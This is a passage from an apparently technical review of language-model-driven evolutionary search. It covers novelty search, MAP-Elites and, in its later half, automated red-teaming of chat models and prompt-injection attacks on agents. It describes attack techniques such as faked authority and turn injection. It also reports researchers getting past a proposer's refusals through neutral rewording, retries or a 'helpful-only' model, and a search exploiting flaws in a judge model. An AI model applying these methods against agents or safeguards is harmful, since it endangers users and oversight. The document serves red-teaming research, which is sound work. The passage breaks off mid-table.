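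The path from the starting program to the final best one was short, with a median of six steps on the mathematical problems and four on the contests. Most programs in a run were therefore not ancestors of the best one. The search had to test some of them to learn that they failed, and some may also have contributed indirectly, because several of these systems show the model other programs besides the parent.

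The runs also returned to earlier code, much like the neutral chains. One mutation changed a setting called the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A few iterations later another changed it back, and the original value was later deleted and restored again. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added restored something deleted earlier in the same lineage. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the count also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Part of that rise may be automatic, since deleted lines accumulate and give each new line more to match.

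The form of the request affected how often a DeepSeek model just changed the numbers in existing lines. On one contest problem, these changes made up 20% of the lines it changed when it wrote edits to the parent program, and 2% when it wrote out the whole program each time.

Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model label every edit, and checked 200 of the labels against a person's. Changing numerical settings was the most common kind of edit, but other kinds were more likely to raise the score. Replacing a core part of the algorithm had an *odds ratio* of 1.55, so if 20% of other edits raised the score, about 28% of these would. The ratio was 1.61 for changes that made the program more efficient. It was highest, at 3.58, for adding or removing an outside software library, but this rests on 104 edits in the one category where the labels proved unreliable.

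Adjusting numbers can be useful. Such edits were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new record as among edits in general. They also often accompanied other changes, since about two thirds of the edits had more than one label. It is less clear whether making them requires a language model.

To find out, the researchers took 36 programs from partway through various runs, froze their structure and tuned up to eight numbers in each. They used *Bayesian optimization*, a standard method that uses earlier scores to choose which settings to try next, and allowed only 24 tests per program. Tuning improved the score of 22 programs. The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score that the evolutionary run eventually reached, and 13 matched or beat it. The most extreme case was a problem about placing points so that they form no small triangles, where the full run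 reached 0.521 and tuning an earlier program reached 0.886. The model's distinctive contribution in these runs was the structure of the program, and much of the later work was numerical tuning that could be done by methods that need less computation.

The good structures were fairly repeatable. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had led to a new record during a run and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered about 76% of the original score. A record-setting program seems to be one of many the model could have written from that prompt, so luck plays a smaller part than a single winning program would suggest.

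Some of the recorded gains didn't carry over to hidden tests. When the contest programs were rescored on these tests, two of the four systems had public scores that rose while their hidden scores fell on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. The longer a search selects programs using a small set of tests, the more chances it has to find one that happens to score well on them.

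### Small improvements and novelty

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why some models propose better candidates than others. They ran 15 models on eight tasks, including planning routes between cities, packing items into bins, writing prompts and finding equations. On each task, all models started with the same population and produced ten children in each of 30 generations. With two repeats, this gave 72,000 candidates. The models are now old, from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

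Models that gave better answers without any evolution usually finished with better ones too, except on the equations. But the final results of models with nearly equal starting ability often differed widely. How often a run beat its own previous best was the best predictor of a good final result, and explained about twice as much of the variation as starting ability did. The average novelty of the candidates, measured as each one's distance from the most similar earlier candidate, explained almost none of it.

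The first finding is partly true by construction, since a run that keeps breaking its own record will usually end with a high score. A second experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a good proposer's children with children from a model that had similar starting ability but improved on its parents less often. On routes and bin packing, results got steadily worse as the share of replaced children grew. The effect was less consistent for prompts. They acknowledge that the two models may have differed in other ways.

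Novelty made a new record more likely only when the candidates in a generation were close together in meaning or behavior. When they were already scattered, extra novelty mostly produced more failures. Small changes to a good solution are more likely than large ones to keep most of what made it good.

The selection rule gave novel programs little chance to help unless they scored well immediately. The software chose parents only from the top 20% of the population, in proportion to their scores, and discarded the lowest scorers whenever the population was full. An unusual program with a mediocre score therefore rarely became a parent, even if its later descendants would have been excellent. The study shows that novelty helps little when a search rewards only immediate success, but it doesn't show that novelty is unimportant in general. Novikov and colleagues report that scoring programs on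 several measures often improves the result on the main one. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures have different structures, and that showing the model a wider range of them leads it to propose more varied ideas.

### One good answer or all of them

All four of these studies judge a run mainly by its best program, so a strong prior often helps and repetition does little harm. Red-teaming has to find every fault, so a proposer can be good at one task and very bad at the other.

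Suppose the library's assistant has ten faults. A narrow proposer exposes one of them with one question in 5, and each of the other nine with one question in 100,000. An even-handed proposer exposes each of the ten with one question in 500. If no question exposes two faults at once, the average waits are as follows.

| Proposer | Questions until the first failure | Questions until all ten faults |
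|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | about 283,000 |
| Even-handed | 50 | about 1,500 |

The second column is the sum of the average number of questions needed to find each new fault. With k equally likely faults left, the next one takes 1/(kq) questions on average, so finding all k takes (1/q) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). The narrow proposer is ten times as fast by the usual standard, but it takes almost 200 times as long to find every fault.

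The preference for short, elegant programs that Georgiev and colleagues describe helps a search in mathematics avoid countless messy constructions that lead nowhere. The same preference may be a weakness when searching for questions that trigger a chat assistant's faults. Those faults may not have elegant causes, and a question that triggers one may look like the kind of clutter that a search with a strong prior for elegance avoids.

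## Novelty search and quality-diversity archives

Fitness sharing, crowding and islands soften the competition between candidates but still select them by fitness. Novelty search ignores fitness and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate of each kind, even when every candidate of that kind scores badly. It is the best-known form of *quality-diversity search*, which looks for many different good candidates instead of a single best one. Both methods can help a search get past dead ends, but neither changes what a proposer tends to write from a given parent.

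### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the full method. For each candidate, the search does the following:

1. It runs the candidate and records its *descriptor*, one or more numbers that summarize what the candidate did. For a robot, this could be the place where it stopped.
2. It measures how far this descriptor is from those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
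3. It averages the distances to the k nearest of these neighbors. The average is the novelty score.
4. It adds the candidate to the archive if the score is above a threshold.

The candidates with the highest scores become parents. In symbols,

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbors of x.

Suppose k = 3 and a robot stops in a crowded corner, 1, 1 and 2 meters from its nearest neighbors. Its novelty is the average of those distances, about 1.3. Another robot stops in an empty corridor, 6, 7 and 8 meters from its nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 7 and it gets more children. As those children fill the corridor, the distances shrink and stopping there becomes less novel. Without the archive, the population could leave the corridor and later get the same high novelty for returning to it.

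### A maze where the obvious score fails

Lehman and Stanley tried this on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in a maze within a fixed time. The search evolves the small neural network that steers the robot. One version rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, measured in a straight line. Another rewarded novelty, using the stopping place as the descriptor. A third chose parents at random. Each version ran 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 tests per run.

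| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random choice of parents) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many tests as the fitness-driven search.

The hard maze has dead ends that are close to the goal but separated from it by a wall. The real route first leads away from the goal, so a robot that has learned only the beginning of the route scores worse than one stuck in a dead end, and selection removes it. Under novelty search, ending in a dead end no longer scores well once a few robots have ended there, and a robot can score higher only by stopping somewhere else. The underlying algorithm already used fitness sharing among networks with similar structures, so protecting structural variety was not enough to solve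 this maze.

A second experiment evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 for those from a search that rewarded distance. The descriptor recorded the robot's position once a second, so walking farther was one way to behave differently. In both experiments, Lehman and Stanley had chosen descriptors in which success would eventually count as new, even though novelty search didn't reward success directly.

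### When being new is too easy

Removing two of the maze's walls let robots wander into open space and nearly ended novelty search's advantage over fitness-driven search. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-driven search solved it in 2. A robot could always stop somewhere new by leaving the maze in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about it.

It is less clear how much the number of measurements in a descriptor matters. When Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions per robot instead of one, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, novelty search did about as well as before. They attribute this to starting evolution with small networks, so that simple behaviors appear before chaotic ones. But in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022), two novelty-based methods reached fewer of the outcomes relevant to the task when the descriptor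 was the robot's entire final state. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns against descriptors that are very large or include features unrelated to the task. *BR-NS* (2021) points out that with many measurements, a point's nearest and farthest neighbors are often almost equally far away, so the novelty score hardly separates candidates.

Text is more like the maze with missing walls, because a proposer can generate new questions for the library forever by changing the title of the picture book. A descriptor has to ignore such changes, so somebody has to decide which differences count. The main objection to novelty search in *Agent Spaces* (2021) is that the variety it achieves therefore depends on the beliefs of the person who set it up.

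Two more experiments on the hard maze show how much the choice of descriptor matters. When the descriptor was only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal. When it was the robot's square on a 4-by-4 grid, the search still solved the maze consistently, but it took about three times as many tests as with exact positions. A descriptor can be coarse as long as it distinguishes the way out from the dead end.

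### MAP-Elites on a grid of sixteen cells

MAP-Elites brings fitness back, but only for comparing candidates of the same kind. The walking robots of 2022 came from a version of it, and so do the attack prompts of Rainbow Teaming. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the algorithm:

1. The user picks a few descriptors and divides each into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell.
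2. The search generates some random candidates and places them in their cells.
3. It picks a filled cell at random, with equal probability for each, and mutates the candidate there.
4. It tests the child and works out which cell it belongs to.
5. If that cell is empty, or the child has higher fitness than the occupant, the child goes in. Otherwise the search discards it and returns to step 3.

Researchers usually report two numbers about the resulting archive. *Coverage* is the share of cells that are filled. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that it is possible to fill, while others divide by all of them. The *QD-score*, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, use to compare algorithms, adds up the fitness of the filled cells:

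QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

Here t is the number of cells and Qᵢ is the best fitness found in cell i, or zero if the cell is empty. The score rises when the search fills a new cell or improves an old one.

For the library's assistant, one descriptor could be the topic of a question (opening hours, loans, events or room bookings) and the other how it gives the day (a weekday, a holiday, a date with the month in words, or digits only). Fitness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how wrong the assistant's answer is. Six invented tests might go like this:

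| Test | Question | Cell | Fitness | What happens | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are you open on Saturday? | hours, weekday | 0.1 | stored | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Are you open on 3 April? | hours, month in words | 0.1 | stored | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Could you tell me if you open on Saturday, please? | hours, weekday | 0.05 | discarded | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Is the Park Road branch open on Saturday? | hours, weekday | 0.9 | replaces question 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
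| 5 | Is my book due on 3 April? | loans, month in words | 0.1 | stored | 3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | Are you open on 3/4? | hours, digits only | 0.9 | stored | 4 | 2.0 |

The archive now looks like this, with coverage of 4/16, or 25%:

| | Weekday | Holiday | Month in words | Digits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 0.9 | empty | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Loans | empty | empty | 0.1 | empty |
| Events | empty | empty | empty | empty |
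| Room bookings | empty | empty | empty | empty |

The question in test 6 is a child of the harmless question in test 2. A search with a single parent soon loses intermediate steps like this, but the archive kept the test 2 question because nothing else was in its cell.

This works well because one of the descriptors is how the day is written in the question. If the columns had been polite, blunt, chatty and worried instead, the question about 3 April would have landed in the same cell as the one about Saturday, tied with it and been discarded. A designer who already suspects that date formats matter can test a few dates without an archive. The archive is most useful when the descriptors happen to separate the intermediate steps to a fault that nobody has thought of.

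Pugh and colleagues tested what happens when the descriptors don't do this. They wanted robots that drove in as many different ways as possible through a maze with several routes. One descriptor was which of four directions a robot mainly faced in each fifth of its run, giving 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. A robot can face any sequence of directions without getting near the goal. On two difficult mazes, every search guided by this descriptor alone made less progress than plain fitness-driven search, while every search that used the robot's stopping place made more.

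On the harder of the two mazes, searches guided by the stopping place alone achieved higher QD-scores on the grid of *directions* than searches guided by direction. Searching directly for the kind of variety one wants is therefore not always the best way to get it. A search that used both descriptors at once was among the best on all three mazes in the study.

### The same proposer with different parents

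Novelty search and MAP-Elites change which candidates survive and which become parents. For any particular parent and context, the proposal distribution q stays exactly as it was. If s(x) is the chance that the search picks x as the next parent, the chance that the next child is some candidate c is

P(c) = sum over all stored x of s(x) × q(c | x, context)

An archive changes s and the list of candidates in the sum. The sum is a weighted average of the values of q, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If no stored question leads the proposer to write a date with a slash more than once in 50,000 tries, no rule for choosing among the stored questions will produce such a date more often than that.

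If some stored question does lead there, the archive can help a lot. Mouret and Clune searched for neural networks that recognize patterns and traced where the networks in an archive came from. Most had parents in nearby cells, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across the grid. Randomly generated networks might mostly land in the middle of such a grid, but an archive can approach a corner one cell at a time. MAP-Elites filled more cells than random generation with the same number of tests, although the paper is a draft with preliminary data.

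The same mechanism counteracts a language model's drift toward typical answers. In the earlier example, only about 5% of a chain's programs were unusual in the long run. Suppose the search instead keeps an archive with equal numbers of typical and unusual programs and chooses parents evenly from it. With the same probabilities as before (80% of an unusual program's children are unusual, and 1% of a typical program's), the share of unusual children becomes 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 40%. The share rises because half the parents are now unusual, even though the model's bias toward typical programs hasn't changed.

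That calculation assumes that the model usually builds on an unusual parent. If it rewrote every parent into the same form, the archive would have no variety to preserve. Some prompts came close to this in the neutral chains that Gurkan and colleagues ran. Their chains hardly ever left the starting skeleton, so an archive sorted by structure would have stayed almost empty.

### The cost of choosing parents evenly

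Choosing parents equally from all cells takes many proposals when only a few cells can lead to a discovery. Suppose an archive has 100 filled cells and only one of the stored candidates can produce a discovery, which it does once in 200 tries on average. The search picks that parent about once in 100 proposals, so the discovery takes an average of 100 × 200 = 20,000 proposals. Always using that parent would reduce the average to 200, but there is usually no way to identify it beforehand. With ten such parents among the 100, the average falls to 2,000.

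The earlier failure required two changes, each with odds of 1 in 200. Keeping the halfway candidate in an archive of 100 cells roughly halves the wait for the second change, compared with waiting for both at once. With more than about 200 filled cells, the search picks the halfway candidate so rarely that a single mutation of an ordinary parent will probably produce both changes first. The grid for the walking robots had 1,728 cells. If all were full and only one was useful, a discovery with odds of 1 in 200 would take about 346,000 proposals. A run of a million small programs is long enough for that, but a run of 5,000 calls to a large model is not.

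A finer grid therefore keeps more halfway steps but uses each less often. When Pugh and colleagues favored parents from sparsely explored areas, choosing them in proportion to their novelty, MAP-Elites made no more progress through the two difficult mazes than when all parents were equally likely to be chosen. It did better when each cell also had a second slot, where weaker candidates had a 30% chance of being kept. Both comparisons used the stopping place as the descriptor.

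### Separate runs, similar behavior

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve programs for Core War, with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, writing the mutations. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. Each round, the search evolves a warrior to beat the winners of all earlier rounds, so the opponents keep changing. The archive sorts warriors by two descriptors: how many parallel threads a warrior starts and how much of the memory it uses.

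When Kumar and colleagues replaced the archive's grid with a single cell, so that every warrior competed with every other, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. Having many cells helped even though each round needed only one winner.

They then compared 96 runs that had started from different human-written warriors. They described each winner's behavior by its scores against 317 human-written opponents, and its code by an embedding of the source text. Over the rounds, the winners from separate runs became more alike in behavior and better at beating opponents they had never met, but their code stayed as varied as before.

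Selection alone could explain this convergence. Every run rewarded warriors that could beat many opponents, and if few strategies do that well, separate runs should arrive at similar ones. Kumar and colleagues compare it to eyes, which evolved independently in different animals. But all 96 runs used the same model, whose biases may have pushed them in the same direction, and there were no matching runs with random mutation to separate the two causes. The effect is also weak, since it appears only in averages over many runs, and if the fitted trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

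The varied code is hard to reconcile with the neutral chains, where program structure repeated. Different measurements may partly explain this. Gurkan and colleagues reduced programs to skeletons, while an embedding of the full source text also reflects details that don't affect structure. The comparison also covers only the winners of each run, so it doesn't show whether the 96 archives held the same range of warriors.

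*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) examined the archives themselves, using the same system with newer models and a slightly different pair of descriptors. A single model filled 63.0% of the cells on average. Four copies of one model that exchanged their winners, with the same total number of calls, filled 59.0%. A mixture of four models filled 80.6%, so at least some of the cells that a single model left empty can be filled, though others may be impossible to fill. Donaghy and Rastogi describe a model's blind spots as permanent gaps in its archive. That may overstate what searches with about 250 calls per round can show, but running more copies of the same model did not close the gaps.

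Coverage may also stop growing well before a run ends. In *TurboEvolve* (2026), which also uses a language model as its operator, coverage rose quickly and then fluctuated, while the average quality of the filled cells stayed about the same. The remaining cells may be impossible to fill, or the model may rarely write anything that belongs in them.

### When the model also sorts the results

Simple programs can't tell a romance from a horror story the way they can count a warrior's threads. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a version of MAP-Elites in which language models write the variants, rate their quality and decide which cell each one belongs to.

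In the poetry experiment, GPT-4 both wrote the poems and rated them. The grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones, and quality ran from 1 to 10, so the maximum QD-score was 250. Each method produced 200 poems.

| Method | QD-score |
|---|---|
| Rewrite a poem from the archive in a different genre and tone | 130 |
| Rewrite the same starting poem every time | 99 |
| Write a new poem with no parent | 76 |

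The first two rows of this table come close to a direct test of what an archive adds. Both methods used the same model to rewrite an existing poem, but only one had varied parents. Varied parents raised the score by about a third.

Even so, some cells stayed empty, including those for limericks. GPT-4 can write a limerick when asked, but it seldom chose to when the prompt asked only for a different genre, whichever poem it was rewriting. Naming a randomly chosen genre and tone in the prompt fixed this by changing the proposal distribution. With that change, rewriting poems from the archive scored about the same as asking for a poem of a random genre and tone with no parent.

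*EliteReplay* (2026) applies the same idea more systematically to a model solving training problems. Its prompts name an approach that no stored solution to the problem uses yet, and the software counts earlier attempts so that it doesn't keep requesting an approach the model can't carry out. But a prompt can only name approaches that somebody has already listed, so the problem of choosing descriptors returns.

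The QD-scores for poetry also rely on GPT-4's ratings of poems it generated itself. For short stories and opinion pieces, a separately trained model did the rating, and people checked a sample of the results. They agreed with the model's categories 83% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (80%), so the sorting was reasonable for simple categories such as happy and tragic endings. The gains in quality and variety are more doubtful. The method did significantly better than all the alternatives when scored by the model, but was practically level with sampling repeatedly from one fixed prompt when scored by people (0.772 against 0.767). Human and model ratings also diverged among the texts that the model rated almost perfect, and the researchers suspect that the search was exploiting flaws in the judge model.

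When the same model writes questions and judges the answers, its prior can affect both steps. Suppose the library's proposer writes a question like "Are you open on 3/4?" once in 50,000 tries, and the judge usually reads the date as the fourth of March, as the assistant does, so it rates the wrong answer as correct. If the judge marks the answer wrong one time in five, the average wait for a recorded failure grows from 50,000 proposals to 250,000. A judge could also file the question under "month in words", where it would compete with a different kind of question.

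When a language model judges novelty, an archive can also grow without gaining much variety. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model compared each new candidate with its nearest neighbors and decided whether it was new enough to store. The archive kept growing throughout the run, but the average distance in meaning between its entries changed little after about 100 tests, probably because the new entries differed from their neighbors but lay within the range the archive already covered.

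Replacing the judge with a similarity measure still requires choosing the measure. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) grouped 3,139 prompts using two similarity measures, the distance between their embeddings and whether a model classified one prompt as implying the other. At the same threshold, the two measures produced different groups, and the implication measure put prompts on unrelated topics together under one of the two grouping methods. Searches that preserved more groups did not necessarily end with more variety among their best prompts.

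*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests using several judges, in the hope that they make different mistakes. This needs checking, because different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. Researchers could have people label a sample of candidates, then count how often the judges make the same mistakes. If two judges each miss 20% of the failures independently, both will miss 4%, but if they miss the same ones, the second judge won't catch any additional failures.

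## Whether model-written attacks narrow the coverage of red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, one language model often writes the attacks, another answers them, and a third decides whether each answer counts as a failure. Several studies from 2026 found that attacks became less varied as a search went on. Rewarding successful attacks explains at least part of this, but the studies don't show how much the attacking model's own tendencies contribute. Other results suggest that models can write a wide range of attacks when told which kinds to try.

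### How Rainbow Teaming works

Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and others published in 2024, set the pattern for many later systems. It is a version of MAP-Elites with a 10 × 10 grid. One descriptor is the risk category of a prompt, such as fraud or violence. The other is its style, such as role play, slang or misspellings. The search repeats these steps:

1. It picks a stored prompt as the parent and a cell of the grid as the destination, favoring cells whose current prompt is weak.
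2. A language model rewrites the parent to fit the destination's risk category, then rewrites the result to fit its style.
3. The software discards the child if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. The target answers the child.
5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. If the new answer is more harmful, the child takes the cell.

Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the target cell before mutating a prompt and names that cell in the proposer's instructions. This changes the proposal distribution, as naming a genre did in the poetry experiment. More than 90% of the resulting prompts succeeded against each model that Samvelyan and colleagues attacked.

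Later systems modify the general pattern. Ferret, also from 2024, generates several child prompts at a time and uses a scoring model to choose among them. Shelar and Desell replace the grid with groups of similar prompts. Other researchers drop the archive and train the attacking model instead.

### Where the model's habits enter

A prior can enter this kind of search through its seeds, its rewriting, the labels on its grid and its judge.

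Shelar and Desell began every run with the same 50 seed prompts from four publicly available safety datasets, and they warn that the topics their searches covered depend on this choice. In one configuration, 70 top-scoring prompts belonged to no group, and 34 of them were associated with a single seed about attacking databases.

Seeds also have a lasting influence on the techniques that attacks use. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) studied *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In one of their searches, a model reworked a single hand-written attack up to 600 times per scenario. About 99% of the successful attacks from that search still used at least one technique from the original.

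Rewritten attacks reflect the proposer's refusals as well as its ordinary preferences. To get around the refusals, Damianakis and Psounis worded their requests neutrally and retried once after a refusal. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) is a paper about OpenAI's automated attacker. For the same purpose, one of its experiments used an internal "helpful-only" model, which has not learned to refuse.

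The proposer can also share the target's weaknesses. Shelar and Desell used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the prompts and to answer them. The model will seldom write kinds of text that were rare in its training, and it may also handle them badly. If so, the search would tend to miss the prompts most likely to expose its weaknesses.

The grid's labels limit which attacks the search targets, and the attacks written for each label also depend on how the model interprets it. A model prompted for misspellings will probably produce the ones most common in its training data, while a person typing on a phone may make others.

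The failures a search finds depend on how the answers are scored. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two scoring methods in a search for failures in Llama-3-8B. With judge models that checked for ten kinds of harm, the search found failures in 370 cells of its grid. With a standard toxicity classifier, it filled nearly as many cells but found failures in only 288. Toxicity classifiers detect violent or hateful language but often miss misinformation or privacy violations written in a neutral tone.

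Safety filters can also block the judge. When Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label the techniques in successful attacks, the provider's filter blocked 5.2% of the calls. This affected attackers unevenly, removing about 10% of one attacker's successes on the main benchmark and 5% of another's.

### Variety among the best prompts

Shelar and Desell ran each configuration of their search ten times, with 2,000 tests per run. They tracked the average distance between the embeddings of the 50 highest-scoring prompts found so far. This distance fell in every configuration, including those that protected groups of unusual prompts.

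Part of the fall in average distance is automatic. Each run starts with 50 prompts from mixed sources, so at first the "top 50" are all the seeds. Any search that replaces weak seeds with variations on strong ones will reduce the average distance, whatever its mutation operator. Shelar and Desell say the fall is consistent with selection pressure from ranking prompts by fitness. All their configurations used the same operators, so the experiment can't show how much the model's tendencies contributed.

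Fitness scores alone can hide how narrow a search is. Two of the configurations reached the same median fitness of 0.80 for their top 50 prompts. In one, the best-scoring groups had 20 different topic labels among 21 groups. In the other, nearly all the grouped prompts fell into a single group.

### Attackers that train on their own successes

In reinforcement learning, the attacking model writes a batch of attacks, and training then makes the successful ones more probable. Selection therefore changes the model's proposal distribution, which an archive leaves unchanged.

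Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to attack a smaller one, Phi-4-mini, while training the smaller model to resist. Before each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and it was rewarded only for attacks that succeeded.

Tava measured variety on a separate set of requests. For each request, let d be the average embedding distance between the attacks written for it. Then

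diversity retention = (sum of d after training) ÷ (sum of d before training)

A value of 1 means that the attacks for each request are as varied as before. After 24 updates, the three runs had values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

The mix of tactics also changed. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end. In two of the runs, however, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling.

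Longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, and the attacks grew longer during training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention was slightly higher, at 0.68 to 0.72. Tava looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, which can exaggerate an effect. But the three runs gave very similar results, and in each, attacks became less varied for at least 22 of the 25 requests that could be compared.

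In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by comparing three versions of the training, with one run of each.

| Version | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and target both train | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Only the attacker trains | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Both train, attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 |

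Narrowing happened even when the target never changed, so the target's adaptation can't be the main cause. Adaptation may even have delayed the narrowing by making old attacks stop working. Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to rewarding attacks for success but not for variety.

An opening with a modest advantage in success rate can come to dominate the attacks. In the version where both models trained, Tava recorded the most common four-word opening at each update. During updates 7 to 12, attacks with this opening succeeded 35% of the time and the others 21%. If each update multiplied the odds of using an opening by the ratio of these rates, 0.35/0.21, or 1.67, an opening with a 10% share would reach 85% after about eight updates. The real training rule is more complicated, and the most common opening can change, but the result was similar. The most common opening's share rose from 7 to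 16% in updates 7 to 11 to between 83 and 88% in updates 21 to 24.

Late in that run, the attacker had almost stopped using openings other than the leading one, though attacks with those openings still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the leading one. A tester who compared only the wording would have missed this, because attacks for the same request shared about as few three-word phrases at the end of the run as at the start.

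Both studies compare a trained attacker with the same model before training, so they show how rewarding success changes a model's attacks, but not how narrow the range of attacks was to begin with. An evolutionary search that uses a model with fixed weights to propose attacks would probably narrow less, because no training update makes the model less likely to produce the attacks that the search has abandoned.

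Wallace and colleagues list variety among their goals for GPT-Red and say that a strong attacker should not settle on a single style. They train GPT-Red against a varied group of targets so that it can't rely on one target's quirks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single target.

### Techniques that a general attacker leaves out

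Embedding distances don't show which attacks are missing. Damianakis and Psounis instead count techniques, using a list that sorts prompt injections by how their text is constructed. An injection might fake the source of a message, disguise the text, appeal to authority or set up a role play. The list has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

Their attacker, AutoPI, has two modes. In a *sweep*, a model writes one attack for every sub-technique and then reworks those that fail. In the other, the model spends all its attempts reworking one hand-written attack. The table compares both modes with two attackers built to succeed as often as possible. Climbing the Hill trains its model by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner collects a library of successful strategies beforehand. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, working as an agent on a benchmark of 949 scenarios.

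| Attacker | Scenarios where it succeeded | Techniques that succeeded, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed attack, tried once | 10.4% | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, reworking one attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, sweep | 42.9% | 31 |

Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the sweep but used fewer techniques, and more than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. The adaptive attackers' success rates come from runs within the same computing budget, while the technique counts come from longer runs where available.

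The two AutoPI rows are especially informative because they share the same attacking model, target, judge and budget of 529 attempts per scenario. Reworking one attack succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios and used 20 techniques, while the sweep succeeded in 42.9% and used 31. The model could write the extra techniques, but it rarely did so until its instructions named them. One of these, writing whole instructions in another language, broke a scenario that the fixed attack had not.

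Using one list both to guide a search and to grade it is somewhat circular. To reduce this problem, the researchers showed the labeling model only the text of each attack, not the technique AutoPI had specified. Attackers with more successes also have more chances to show a new technique, so the researchers compared samples of 98 successes each. The sweep still showed the most techniques, averaging 22.9, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. On a second benchmark with only 41 scenarios, the order reversed when samples were the same size. PIMiner's attacks each combined several techniques, which raises the total when there are few successes.

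The sweep also missed things. Three techniques, including emotional appeals, worked for at least one of the other attackers but never for AutoPI.

Damianakis and Psounis also cite a result from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts at each. When the attacker could use only *turn injection*, which makes planted text look like a separate message in the conversation, the figure was 36%.

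The gap is large. Suppose all attempts are independent and all scenarios are equally hard. If 150 attempts at turn injection leave 36% of scenarios unbroken, then 75 attempts leave 60%, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The general attacker therefore did no better than one that used turn injection for 75 attempts and wasted the other 75. This estimate is rough, because scenarios differ in difficulty and attackers learn from their failures.

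An attacker with more freedom found fewer failures, so what an attacker tends to try can make a target look safer than it is. But these figures don't show that a language model's prior caused this. An attacker that follows its early successes might abandon turn injection after a few failed attempts, even if its model had no initial preference.

Safety training on a narrow set of attacks can also make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. In an experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe, researchers added attacks clustered around two templates to a model's safety training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

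### A grid that language models fill easily

The results of Munshi and colleagues seem to point the other way. They divided prompts into a 25 × 25 grid of 625 cells using two descriptors, how indirectly the prompt makes its request and how much authority the writer claims. Each method had 15,000 queries.

PAIR and TAP, two of the methods in the table, use a language model to revise attacks based on the target's answers. TAP explores several revisions at once in a tree. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a prompt, and "random" means sampling prompts without an archive.

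| Method | Llama-3-8B: cells filled | Llama-3-8B: cells with a failure | GPT-OSS-20B: cells filled | GPT-OSS-20B: cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
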